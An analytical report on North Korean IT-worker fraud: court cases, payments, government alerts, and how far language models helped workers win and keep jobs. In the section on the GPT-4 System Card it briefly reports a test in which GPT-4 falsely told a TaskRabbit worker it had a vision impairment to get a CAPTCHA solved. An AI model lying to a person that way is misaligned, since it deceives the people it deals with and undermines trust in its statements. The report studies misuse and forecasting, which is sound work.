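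The average payment per company in the Florida case can mislead, because it is about $87,000 or $15,000 depending on which companies one counts. The $866,255 from ten companies is 92 per cent of the $943,069 that prosecutors later gave for the whole case. If both figures are complete, the other 54 or more companies paid about $77,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 each, which would cover a few days' work or a small freelance job. But both figures are minimums, and investigators may not have traced the rest of the payments.

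The totals from November 2025 have a similar problem. The Justice Department reported $2.2 million from 136 companies across the five guilty pleas. But the wages in Prince's case and the army case add up to $2.2 million without the "hundreds of thousands of dollars" that employers paid Didenko's customers. The 40 companies in Didenko's case appear to be included in the 136, but their payments appear to be missing from the total, so dividing the total by 136 would make the average per company too low.

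A few of the court papers give better evidence of how long the jobs lasted. In the Georgia theft case, the Atlanta company hired one of the men in about December 2020, and he allegedly stole from it about 15 months later, in March 2022. His colleague allegedly stole from the Serbian company after working there for about nine months. The St. Louis indictment describes workers who stayed for years and earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from one employer. Such long jobs sharply raise an average. If one company pays $300,000 and five others dismiss the worker before the first payday, the average is still $50,000 per company.

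Chapman's laptops also suggest that many of the jobs had ended. She had about 90 in her house and had sent 49 devices abroad, a total of about 140, which is fewer than half the number of companies. Some companies may never have sent a laptop, but she had probably returned many laptops after the company dismissed the worker or the contract ended.

Workers can earn a lot even when their jobs are short. The St. Louis figures come to about $113,000 per programmer per year, or $9,400 a month, if the companies employed 130 people throughout the six years. That is close to the $10,000 a month that some of their superiors demanded. In the Knoot case, a single persona brought in about $19,000 a month from four companies. Workers can make up for short or poorly paid jobs by holding several at once, but this requires them to keep applying and interviewing.

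### Do the records mention language models?

The Justice Department and IRS announcements of the Chapman, Knoot, St. Louis, Florida, Massachusetts and Georgia cases do not describe the workers using a language model or any other AI tool. The words "artificial intelligence" appear in the Massachusetts case, but only because the California defence contractor makes equipment that uses the technology. The announcements are summaries, so the longer indictments, plea agreements or sentencing papers could still mention a chatbot.

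The Ohio case is the most likely to mention AI, because the scheme continued until about July 2025, after OpenAI's first two case studies. VOA read the 58-page indictment and reported some unusual methods, none of which involves AI. The conspirators abroad allegedly told a facilitator to hire an actor for an in-person interview, and to use a stolen credit card to pay for ads recruiting actors. One fake employee avoided the camera by submitting a form supposedly signed by a psychologist.

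Two news reports connect the prosecutions with AI. SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* attributes "AI-generated credentials" to the St. Louis indictment. BleepingComputer's *US disrupts North Korean IT worker "laptop farm" scheme in 16 states*, on the nationwide action of June 2025, refers to identities created "with the help of AI tools". Neither claim appears in the Justice Department's announcement. The reporters may have found the detail in the full court papers or added it from what they knew about the scheme. Without a quotation from the papers, neither report is good evidence that prosecutors made the claim in court.

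The August 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *North Korean IT Workers Use AI for Fraudulent Remote Employment*, is even weaker evidence about the courts. According to the entry, workers used ChatGPT for interview answers and AI to alter their faces, and the authorities arrested or charged 39 people. But it names no court case, and the OECD labels the summary "AI generated". The entry may derive from coverage of The Wall Street Journal's investigation, since both mention interview answers and jobs in the United States and Britain. If so, it adds no independent confirmation.

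Outside the courts, the FBI has advised companies to watch for AI and face-swapping in video interviews, according to Digitpatrox's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises*. The advice shows that the bureau takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't identify a worker who got a job this way. Press accounts of the notice that the FBI published alongside the Ohio and Texas actions emphasize paid human help. Help Net Security reports that the workers target Americans under financial stress, and VOA reports that some helpers provide fingerprints for the workers.

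The fact that the announcements don't mention chatbots is weak evidence that the workers didn't use them, because prosecutors had little reason to mention them. To prove wire fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendants used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception. The charge is the same whether a worker wrote the false résumé himself, copied it from a colleague or asked ChatGPT for it. Identity theft likewise depends on whose details the defendants used.

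The investigators also collected much of their evidence in the facilitators' homes, where they could seize laptops, bank records and messages about payment but were unlikely to find prompts. A worker in China who asked a chatbot for help on his own computer would leave few traces in a house in Nashville. If he had used the employer's laptop, some record might survive, but the prosecutors still wouldn't have needed to mention it. Some of the schemes also ended around the time ChatGPT came out, which matters for estimating how much the models added.

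### The joint warning of July 2026

Governments have been more willing than prosecutors to mention AI. In August 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea issued a joint statement on the workers. According to the South China Morning Post (2025), the authorities said that many of the workers relied on AI tools and foreign facilitators to hide their identities. On 31 July 2026 the same three countries published a longer warning with eight others, which VOA lists as Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

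The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) mentions AI in three places. It refers only generally to "the integration of AI" among the workers' methods. It also notes that they may use translation services or large language models to write convincing profiles and messages in a second language. Its list of warning signs for employers includes video that looks manipulated or artificially generated.

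The eleven governments give no examples, numbers or court cases to support these points. They supplied the information themselves and may have intelligence that they can't publish. The alert confirms that these governments believe the workers use AI, and it specifically mentions language models. It doesn't show how common the practice is or whether it has made the workers more successful. North Korea rejected the whole alert, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "a stereotyped political accusation", as reported in The Star's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026).

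In the alert, the governments advise employers to be suspicious of profiles with mistakes or odd phrases that suggest poor machine translation. The alert's note about language models qualifies this warning sign. A worker with a good language model can avoid such mistakes, so employers can infer very little from a well-written profile.

Of the 15 signs in the alert, only that one concerns language. The others include an account holder whose name doesn't match the bank account, several accounts registered with one identity document, and a request for payment in cryptocurrency. The governments also recommend in-person interviews. Those would be harder for the workers to pass with a chatbot, although the Ohio conspirators had allegedly hired an actor to handle them.

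## How much did language models add to the scheme?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much language models add to the scheme's earnings. The models almost certainly save the workers time and improve their English. Anthropic goes much further in its August 2025 case study, arguing that Claude and similar models now supply the engineering skill itself, so North Korea can fill engineering jobs with people who were never trained for them.

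### Anthropic's claim

According to Anthropic, the workers used to train for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. This probably limited the scheme, because the regime could only deploy as many workers as it could train. But the users whose accounts Anthropic examined seemed unable to write code, fix bugs or send a professional message without Claude, and they still passed technical interviews and kept engineering jobs. Anthropic concludes that AI models have "effectively removed" the limit. Its summary describes an "apparent dependency" on AI, which its key findings strengthen to a "complete dependency".

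Part of this claim is that these users can't do the work unaided. The rest is about the size of the scheme, and it assumes that the need for training was what limited it. If something else was the limit, North Korea could recruit any number of beginners who use chatbots and earn little more than before.

### Can the users program without help?

North Korean workers had been getting foreign programming jobs for years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The defendants in the St. Louis case allegedly earned most of their $88 million before then. North Korea therefore already had plenty of people who could program for foreign clients without a language model, and they kept those skills after ChatGPT's release. Less skilled workers may have joined them since, which is roughly what Anthropic suggests.

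Anthropic can only see the people who use Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 workers are active: 1,700 program well and rarely ask for help, while 300 ask about everything. The 300 would produce most of the conversations Anthropic reads, so a description based on them would misrepresent the typical worker.

Heavy use of a model doesn't prove that the workers couldn't do their jobs without it, because a competent developer with three jobs also has good reason to hand over as much work as possible. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic describes a somewhat similar person, a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. To learn whether the workers needed the model or just found it convenient, we would have to watch them work without one, or at least compare their questions with those of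 ordinary developers, and Anthropic published no such comparison.

The best evidence for the claim is that some of the questions were elementary. Besides the questions about Outlook and office small talk, Anthropic shows a user who pastes in the address of a database, including the username and password, and asks what it means. Anyone who had built a few web services would recognise the address, but a developer who only works on the visible part of websites might not, and that kind of work was the largest category of use in Anthropic's data. Another user asks how to set up "this project" and how to develop it. The prompts are simulated, and Anthropic doesn't state how often real ones like them occurred. But Anthropic isn't the only source for the pattern. Eldritch and García, who watched three developers at their fake company, also saw them ask ChatGPT simple questions.

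Some of the beginners may not be North Korean. In June 2025 OpenAI thought that the core group had hired some of the suspected users as contractors, and Anthropic does not separate its accounts into core members and contractors. If contractors asked the elementary questions, those questions are weak evidence about graduates of Kim Chaek University. They could still support Anthropic's conclusion about scale, because a team that can hire untrained people abroad and have a chatbot do their programming no longer depends on North Korean graduates. However, OpenAI did not report that the suspected contractors wrote software for employers.

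Other evidence points to workers with real skill. Mandiant gave the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team a list of projects that suspected workers had taken on in the United Kingdom, including programs that run on a blockchain and a web application with AI features. Mandiant took the list as a sign of broad technical expertise. 38 North notes that the team connects IT workers with thefts from the cryptocurrency project Onyx DAO and the exchange BTCTurk, as well as the Munchables theft. Chatbots were available at the time, so the workers may have had help. But Anthropic describes the workers who used its models as unable to build a simple web page without step-by-step instructions, and people with so little skill seem unlikely to have done this work or carried out these thefts.

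The claim is easier to believe about communication. A chatbot can draft an email in the tone a manager expects and explain what a colleague's joke meant, which Google Translate did poorly or not at all. A good programmer with bad English may therefore be able to keep a salaried job he would once have lost within weeks. Spoken English remains harder, and the team McKenzie followed in 2026 still recruited a woman to make its calls.

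A model's developer can't see whether any of this led to more jobs or more pay. OpenAI states that it cannot independently assess how successful the campaigns were, because that would take information from several other parties. Employers know whom they hired and for how long, while banks and payment companies can see the wages. Anthropic is in the same position. According to CyberScoop, Mandiant said in April 2025 that hundreds of Fortune 500 organisations had unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers, but nobody has publicly matched those workers to the Claude accounts.

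### Was training ever the limit?

In 2022 about 30,000 students at North Korea's top three universities were studying information and communications technology, according to the American advisory of that year. If a degree takes five years, about 6,000 of them finish each year. The whole scheme employs fewer people than that. The monitoring team's estimates for early 2025 add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 workers, including those inside North Korea.

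Not every graduate is good enough, and the weapons programmes and hacking units want them too. Graduates with good English are presumably rarer. Still, North Korea seems to have had more trained programmers than jobs to put them in.

Foreign governments control many of those places. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that in 2024 China repeatedly sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers. In early 2025, the Russian companies on the team's list planned to take on nearly 400 IT workers, when only 150 to 300 were in Russia. Decisions like these change the number of workers abroad whether or not the workers can program.

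The number of North Korean IT workers doesn't seem to have risen sharply since chatbots arrived. According to one member state, the country may have had 1,000 at home and 3,000 abroad in 2021, more than the highest estimate for early 2025. But the figures come from different sources, and the monitoring team also cites a member state's report that the number of teams abroad has kept rising. So it isn't clear whether the workforce has grown or shrunk.

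### Breaking revenue into parts

A simple identity helps to show where a language model could make a difference. The state's yearly revenue from the scheme is:

revenue = workers × jobs held at once × monthly pay × months held × share remitted

Here, monthly pay is the pay for one job, months held is the number of months in the year that a job lasts, and the share remitted is the part of the pay that reaches the state. The formula treats every worker as average. This is crude, because the best workers probably hold more and better-paid jobs, but it makes clear which question each piece of evidence can be used to answer.

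| Term | How a model could raise it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | People need less training in programming or English | Anthropic's elementary questions; worker estimates that show no clear growth |
| Jobs held at once | Each job takes fewer hours | Anthropic's inference, without a count |
| Monthly pay | Workers qualify for better jobs | No comparison over time |
| Months held | Better work delays dismissal; faster applications shorten the gaps between jobs | Most Claude use looked like active employment, but nobody measured how long the jobs lasted |
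| Share remitted | Hardly at all | The state and its agencies take most of the pay anyway |

Models may help most by letting each worker hold more jobs at once. Anthropic writes that each operator can "likely" now hold several positions that would have been impossible without AI. It inferred this from how much work Claude did for them and did not count their jobs. "Impossible" is too strong. In the Tennessee case, a single persona worked for four companies in a scheme that began in July 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also found that workers at one North Korean company in China could often hold more than one job at a time, which it attributes to their many borrowed identities. Still, Anthropic's inference is plausible, because a worker who finishes a day's tasks in three hours can take on more jobs than one who needs eight.

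The share of wages remitted is high and does not depend on how good the chatbot is, though the sources disagree about its size. According to the U.S. Treasury, the government withholds up to 90 per cent of wages (SecurityWeek quotes the statement). The monitoring team's breakdown adds up to at least 55 to 60 per cent.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Without language models, a group of 100 workers holds an average of 1.5 jobs each. Each job pays $5,000 a month and lasts eight months of the year, and 80 per cent of the pay reaches the state. With models, the group can add 20 less-trained recruits, everyone can handle two jobs, and the jobs last nine months.

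The last column adds a limit: the group's facilitators can only support 160 jobs that year.

| | Without models | With models | With models and a limit of 160 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Jobs held by each | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Jobs in total | 150 | 240 | 160 |
| Monthly pay per job | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Months held | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Share remitted | 80% | 80% | 80% |
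| Yearly revenue | $4.80 million | $8.64 million | $5.76 million |

Without the limit, revenue rises by 80 per cent because three smaller increases multiply: 20 per cent more workers, a third more jobs per worker and an eighth more months per job. With the limit, revenue rises by only 20 per cent. Most of that comes from jobs lasting longer, and the rest from ten additional jobs.

In the last column, the 20 new recruits add nothing because 80 workers with two jobs each could fill all 160 places. Even if Anthropic is right that beginners can now do the work, the state would gain nothing from deploying them in this case.

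Facilitators who know they are scarce can also charge more. If their higher fees reduce the share remitted from 80 to 70 per cent, revenue in the last column falls to $5.04 million, only 5 per cent more than the group earned without models.

### Are facilitators really the bottleneck?

How much the models added therefore depends on whether facilitators and identities are in short supply. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gives some reason to think they are. Workers inside North Korea can earn about as much as those abroad, but they rely more on foreign facilitators to get jobs and move money, which makes their arrangements easier to disrupt. The team considers better access to facilitators and banks one advantage of sending workers overseas.

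Moving the money can also depend on a few people. One sanctioned businessman in Vietnam converted about $2.5 million, including earnings from IT work, into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. A chatbot can't do this job, so a team that loses someone like him needs to find another person it can trust with the money.

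The fees that facilitators earned, however, suggest that their help was not scarce, since people selling a scarce and risky service would normally charge more. *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the workers paid Knoot $15,100, about 6 per cent of the more than $250,000 that his scheme brought in. Prince received $89,000, about 9 per cent of the pay in his case, though others in the group presumably took fees as well. The American facilitators in the Wangs' scheme earned less than 14 per cent between them. Chapman alone helped workers at 309 companies, so one willing person can sometimes support a great many jobs.

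But these cases date from 2024 or earlier, and facilitators' work has become more dangerous since. By May 2026, Gerut had counted at least nine Americans sent to prison for it since 2025, and the FBI's searches in Texas came after that. The supply of facilitators probably limits the scheme more now than it did when Chapman kept laptops in her house.

The bottleneck argument applies best to salaried jobs at American companies. Freelance work needs a borrowed account but usually no laptop, so a worker who can do twice as much work may earn nearly twice as much. Models can also ease the bottleneck a little, since workers have used them to write posts that recruit helpers.

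### What the revenue estimates show

National revenue estimates show no sign that language models transformed the scheme. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from its IT workers in 2024, which it calls "a modest decrease from the prior year". ChatGPT was available throughout both years, so comparing them doesn't show what the scheme would have earned without chatbots.

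The revenue estimates don't rule out an effect from the models. Repatriations from China and American prosecutions may have cost the scheme more revenue than the models added, in which case revenue would have fallen further without them. The estimated range is also so wide that revenue could rise from $400 million to $750 million in a year and stay within it.

Gerut cites an older UN estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. The monitoring team's range is at least a third higher at both ends, but this doesn't show that AI increased revenue. The two estimates come from different bodies, and the team believes that revenue fell between 2023 and 2024.

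The team's figures for workers, pay and revenue don't fit together well. It puts the average wage at $10,000 a month for workers overseas and about the same for those at home. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of the team's revenue range. For 3,200 workers to earn $800 million, each would have to bring in almost $21,000 a month. The team calls its worker count conservative and mentions people who earn up to $100,000 a month, so uncounted workers or high earners may explain the gap. The average wage is also uncertain, because the team takes it from two news reports, one of them about the St. Louis indictment.

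The U.S. Treasury puts revenue for 2024 at "nearly $800 million". It doesn't explain how it reached that figure or why the figure is so near the top of the monitoring team's range, and it doesn't mention AI. The United States belongs to the team, so this may be the same estimate without the lower end. CBN News' *DOJ Breaks Up North Korean Scheme that Stole Nearly $1 Billion* reports the Treasury's estimate as more than $800 million and rounds it up further in the headline. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, keeps the full range but presents it as what the workers earn each year.

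It is also unclear whether these totals include everything the workers earn or only what the state receives. If $800 million is the workers' gross pay, the state would get $440 million at a 55 per cent share and $720 million at 90 per cent. That uncertainty alone could be larger than the effect of the models.

### What the incident counts show

Security companies report much faster growth. CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) states that the workers infiltrated more than 320 companies between July 2024 and June 2025, an increase of 220 per cent. That implies about 100 companies the year before. CrowdStrike attributes the growth to the workers' use of generative AI at every stage of hiring and employment. In reporting this explanation, Fortune (2025) attributes most of the workers' success to automating how they get and keep jobs.

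CyberScoop describes the figure as more than 320 incidents that CrowdStrike investigated, close to one a day. That caseload grows when there is more fraud, but also when the company gains customers or employers learn what to look for. The first arrests of American facilitators made news in 2024, and a manager who had read about them was more likely to report a developer who never turned on his camera. ChatGPT was available throughout both of the years that CrowdStrike compares, so its availability alone can't explain why the count tripled, though better models or wider use of them might.

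CrowdStrike's later figures suggest slower growth:

| Period | CrowdStrike's figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | Over 320 companies, up 220% | Only cases that CrowdStrike found |
| 2025 | Activity doubled | No definition of activity |
| March 2025 and March 2026 | 33 and 45 operations | Two single months |
| April 2025 to May 2026 | 47% of state-backed activity against technology companies | A share, which also changes when other groups do more or less |

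The doubling comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the monthly counts from Gerut, and the share from NDTV. The monthly counts differ by 36 per cent, far less than the growth in the first row. All the figures concern the group CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima. Anthropic lists the same name for the hackers behind Contagious Interview, so the broader measures of "activity" may include attacks on job-seekers as well as fraud against employers.

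Incidents can increase without the scheme earning more money. If employers started catching the workers after three months instead of nine, a team of workers would need three times as many jobs to earn the same wages, and investigators would see three times as many cases. CrowdStrike's tripled count and the modest fall in revenue reported by the monitoring team could therefore both be right, although the periods they cover only partly overlap.

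Pressure from the authorities can also spread the fraud to new places. CyberScoop reported that Okta, which sells login and identity software, found the workers applying for jobs in more industries and more countries. Okta thought greater awareness and law enforcement might be one reason, and called its data a small sample of the scheme. A security company in Germany might then record a sharp rise in cases only because American employers had become more careful.

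None of these estimates isolates the effect of AI. That would require comparing similar teams with and without language models, or following one team before and after it started using them, while keeping track of its facilitators. One team's leaked files might allow a rough before-and-after comparison, if they go back far enough and include its earnings.

### Newer models

The usage data that Anthropic and OpenAI published describe models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at programming, so Anthropic's claim that an untrained person can hold an engineering job may be closer to the truth in late 2026 than it was when published. More capable models would mainly let more people do the work and let each person hold more jobs, but a shortage of facilitators cancels those gains, as the worked example shows.

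CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers still called the operation "high tempo, low sophistication" in his May 2026 interview with Gerut. He said the workers go for any opening they find, though they have become very good at looking like ideal candidates.

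## Did anyone foresee it?

People foresaw parts of it. By the middle of 2022, American agencies had described the IT worker scheme in detail, and the FBI had warned about applicants who used AI to deceive interviewers for remote programming jobs. Four years earlier, researchers had predicted that AI would make labour-intensive deception cheaper. Predictions that the workers would use a chatbot to do the job once hired are much harder to find, although most of the activity in Anthropic's 2025 case study looked like this.

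Whether the case was "unanticipated" depends on what the word means. It could mean any of these:

- Nobody outside North Korea knew about the scheme.
- People knew about the scheme, but nobody expected AI to play a part in it.
- Somebody expected AI to play a part, but no developer tested its models for this use.
- Developers had the general harm on their lists, but gave it low priority.

A developer can't prepare for a scheme that nobody has heard of. But if police had already warned about this one, developers could have read the warnings, and if developers had listed fraud as a risk but ranked it too low, they could have ranked it higher.

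The scheme itself was publicly known before ChatGPT came out, since the UN panel and the American advisory of May 2022 had both described it. The other three claims take longer to check.

### Warnings from the police

The FBI published a short notice, *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*, six weeks after the advisory. WilmerHale's *FBI Warns That Scammers Are Using Deepfakes to Apply for Sensitive Jobs* (2022) dates the notice to 28 June. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as a name and an identity number. A deepfake is a video, picture or recording convincingly altered to show a person doing or saying something they never did.

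The FBI had received more complaints about applicants who used deepfakes and stolen identities to seek remote jobs, including in programming and databases. In some interviews, the voice didn't match the lip movements on camera, or the sound of a cough or sneeze didn't match the video. Background checks showed that some applicants had given other people's details.

The FBI's notice comes close to describing the IT worker scheme. Five months before ChatGPT, it publicly connected AI with false identities and remote programming jobs. It doesn't mention North Korea, language models or what applicants do once hired. The FBI knew about the North Koreans, because it had helped write the May advisory. But a complaint from an employer or a victim of identity theft rarely shows who the applicant really is, and some of these applicants may have been ordinary criminals.

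The presumed motive was also different. The FBI noted that some of the jobs gave access to customers' details, financial data and company databases, and WilmerHale, a law firm, suggested that the applicants might want access to networks and data. A data thief can leave as soon as he has the data, but an applicant who wants the salary has to write acceptable code and answer his manager's emails for months, and he needs a language model for that far more than he needs a false face. An employer who prepared only for data thieves would watch the interview closely and give little thought to how the new developer did his work.

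Europol, the European Union's police agency, had examined ChatGPT by 27 March 2023, less than four months after its release (press release reproduced in Euro Security's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023)). In workshops, its experts tested how ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal uses, according to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*. The experts, who worked on organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and other fields, concluded that language models could help with a significant number of criminal activities (TechMarketView's *Europol highlights the impact of generative AI on law enforcement* (2023)).

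That conclusion is broad enough to cover job fraud, but also almost any other crime that involves writing. To design a test, a developer would need to know who was likely to do what. Europol was more specific about programming, warning that automatic code generation would be particularly useful to criminals who know little about coding. Anthropic reported something similar more than two years later, but Europol was worried about malicious code, while the North Korean workers mostly wanted help with ordinary websites.

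### Forecasts by researchers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended shortly after ChatGPT came out.

Brundage and colleagues' first prediction was that AI would take over tasks that ordinarily need human labour, intelligence and expertise. Attacks would then cost less, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. In 2025, Anthropic made nearly the same argument about the IT workers when it wrote that North Korea no longer had to train its programmers for years. Brundage and colleagues also expected people to use artificial speech, images and text to impersonate others. They also gave the example of spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for one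 particular recipient.

The IT worker scheme fits less easily into the rest of the framework in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only cases where somebody uses AI to undermine the security of another person, organisation or group. A North Korean who repairs a company's payment page has deceived his employer but hasn't attacked it, and much of the harm comes later, when his pay reaches a weapons programme. The report's definition of malicious use is loose enough to include this, but somebody who read the report for examples of attacks would look out for the phishing email and ignore the request to fix a web page.

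Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper while working at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. People at both companies therefore knew of the general prediction years before the workers started using the companies' models.

In *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues at University College London tried to work out which crimes deserved the most concern. They collected 20 possible crimes from academic papers, news and popular culture, then had a few dozen experts discuss them over two days (ZDNet's *Evil AI*). The experts came from universities, companies, the police, government and state security agencies (Greatrix, *AI enabled future crime*, 2020). They ranked the crimes by how much harm they could do, how much money they could make, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard to stop. The ranking covered the next 15 years, according to the university's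 announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

The experts were most concerned about fake audio and video. One example in ZDNet is a criminal who extorts money by posing as someone's child or other relative on a video call. A job applicant who uses fake video to look like someone else in an interview deceives an employer in the same way. The experts' main concern therefore included impersonation for profit about four and a half years before OpenAI's first case study on the workers.

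The study's method was less likely to turn up the rest of the scheme, because newspapers and films favour crimes that make a good story, and getting daily help with code doesn't make one. If the scheme had been on the list, it might have ranked quite high, because it earns a lot of money and is hard to detect. The experts would probably have disagreed about the harm, which is modest for most employers but much larger if one counts the weapons the money helps fund.

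### What OpenAI feared, and what it found

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., March 2022) describes what happened next. The company had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It had built its rules and detection systems around the misuse it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model.

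OpenAI went on to catch hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. It gives role-play of racist fantasies and spam promoting dubious medical products as examples, but doesn't mention job fraud.

OpenAI based one of GPT-3's safeguards on a poor forecast. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text the model could produce. In a later trial, the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger. The limit couldn't have stopped the IT workers either, since an email to a manager or an answer to an interview question is short.

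Almost three years before its first case study on the North Korean IT workers, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that misuse often took different forms from those it feared most. It also asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to anticipate.

A year later, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the risks of the model it released in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts helped examine GPT-4. The card lists 12 areas of risk, including disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and economic impacts. Fraud isn't one of them, though OpenAI says the list covers only "some of" the risks it explored.

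The experts did test some of the skills that fraud requires. Given enough background about a target, GPT-4 could write realistic deceptive messages, and one expert used it to draft phishing emails to a company's employees. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a request for a way to launder money undetected. Deceptive messages and money laundering are both somewhat relevant to the IT worker scheme, but neither covers the ordinary requests that made up most of the workers' use of AI.

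OpenAI's approach to harmful content also left out such requests, including those for a good résumé. OpenAI recognised that the same text can be harmful or harmless depending on how people use it, so it concentrated on content that could do harm in any context, such as instructions for an attack.

The kinds of help the North Korean workers wanted do appear in the card, but as benefits. In the section on economic impacts, OpenAI cites research showing that language models can assist workers with writing and coding, and might match candidates to jobs better. OpenAI considered how this might help honest employees and job-seekers, and worried that some of them might lose their jobs to automation.

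One well-known test in the card does involve deception on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one exercise, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The exercise tested what the model could do by itself, whereas in the IT worker scheme a person does the lying and the model helps him without information about who he is.

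OpenAI also acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It drew mainly on fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and economics. Sanctions enforcement and hiring aren't on the list, although some of the experts had worked on trust and safety at technology companies, which includes dealing with fraud. Brundage and colleagues had recommended in 2018 that a wider range of specialists take part in discussions of AI misuse.

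The fraud still broke OpenAI's usage policies. According to the card, OpenAI designed them to prohibit uses that harm individuals or society, and using a false identity to earn money for a weapons programme clearly does that.

### The disclosure of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that five groups with links to foreign governments had used OpenAI's models. Two of the groups were Chinese, one was Iranian, one was Russian and one was North Korean. Each company published its own account, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

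Both companies therefore knew, a year before OpenAI's first case study on the IT workers, that North Koreans were using language models. But the users they knew about belonged to a different group, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet. This group spies on people who study North Korea, and it had posed as universities and charities to get experts to share their views. It used the models to find such experts, draft phishing messages, read about known software flaws and get help with simple programming.

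Neither account mentions job fraud. The word "fraud" appears once in Microsoft's, in a list of subjects in the introduction, but none of the nine techniques it defines involves looking for work or doing it. Microsoft may still have seen job fraud, because it describes the five groups as a sample of the activity it had observed.

The requests were similar to those seen a year later. OpenAI reported that the groups mostly wanted to look up public information, translate, find errors in code and run basic coding tasks. It judged that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what other tools could do. That may have been right about hacking, but OpenAI wasn't assessing the benefit to somebody who has to keep a job for a year. A small improvement in every email and piece of code can help that person a lot.

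A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares OpenAI's title *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, called the disclosure tangible evidence of risks that people in AI safety had already raised, such as spear phishing. But OpenAI and Microsoft had started from hacking groups that Microsoft was already tracking, so they were likely to find hackers. Their findings support earlier forecasts about hacking but provide little evidence about other kinds of misuse.

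OpenAI's announcements concentrated on the same concerns for the rest of 2024. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) came out in May. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October and stressed defences against state-linked hackers and influence operations in a year of many elections.

In February OpenAI had said it paid attention to the most sophisticated groups because their methods might later spread to others. That reasoning is sensible for hacking, where criminals often copy what governments do first. It applies less well to the IT workers, who use chatbots much as millions of office employees do and had no need to learn this from an elite hacking unit.

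### Which meaning of "unanticipated" holds up

Five of the documents compare with the case as follows:

| Document | Fraud or deception | Job applications | North Korea | A model that helps do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2022 | Medical spam | No | No | No |
| FBI, June 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, March 2023, main text | Phishing, money laundering | Only as a benefit | No | Only as a benefit |
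| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | Mainly phishing | No | Yes | No |

At least some people expected AI to be used in the job applications for this kind of fraud. The FBI reported it in June 2022, and the London experts had put the underlying technique at the top of their list two years earlier. It may still be true that nobody expected the workers to use AI once hired. Clear public predictions from before 2025 that they would rely on language models to do their jobs are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that nobody made one. Such a prediction could be in a security company's report to its clients, a classified assessment or an unrecorded conference talk.

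The GPT-4 system card describes no test in which someone used the model to get or keep a job under a false name. The card covers only one model from one developer, and OpenAI's list of risks was incomplete, so it doesn't show whether any developer ran such a test.

For OpenAI, the last meaning fits best. Its policies already covered the harm in general terms, its experts had tested phishing, and it had seen commercial spam in practice. But until the end of 2024, its publications about misuse mostly covered hacking and influence operations. That order of priorities wasn't obviously wrong, since a company with 50 experts and a few months to examine a new model has good reason to test whether it can help make nerve agents before testing whether it can help write fake résumés.

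These warnings are also easier to connect now that we know what happened. If a developer in 2022 had combined the 20 crimes on the London list with ten groups that might commit them and five ways a model might help, it would have had 1,000 scenarios to consider, most of which would never have occurred.

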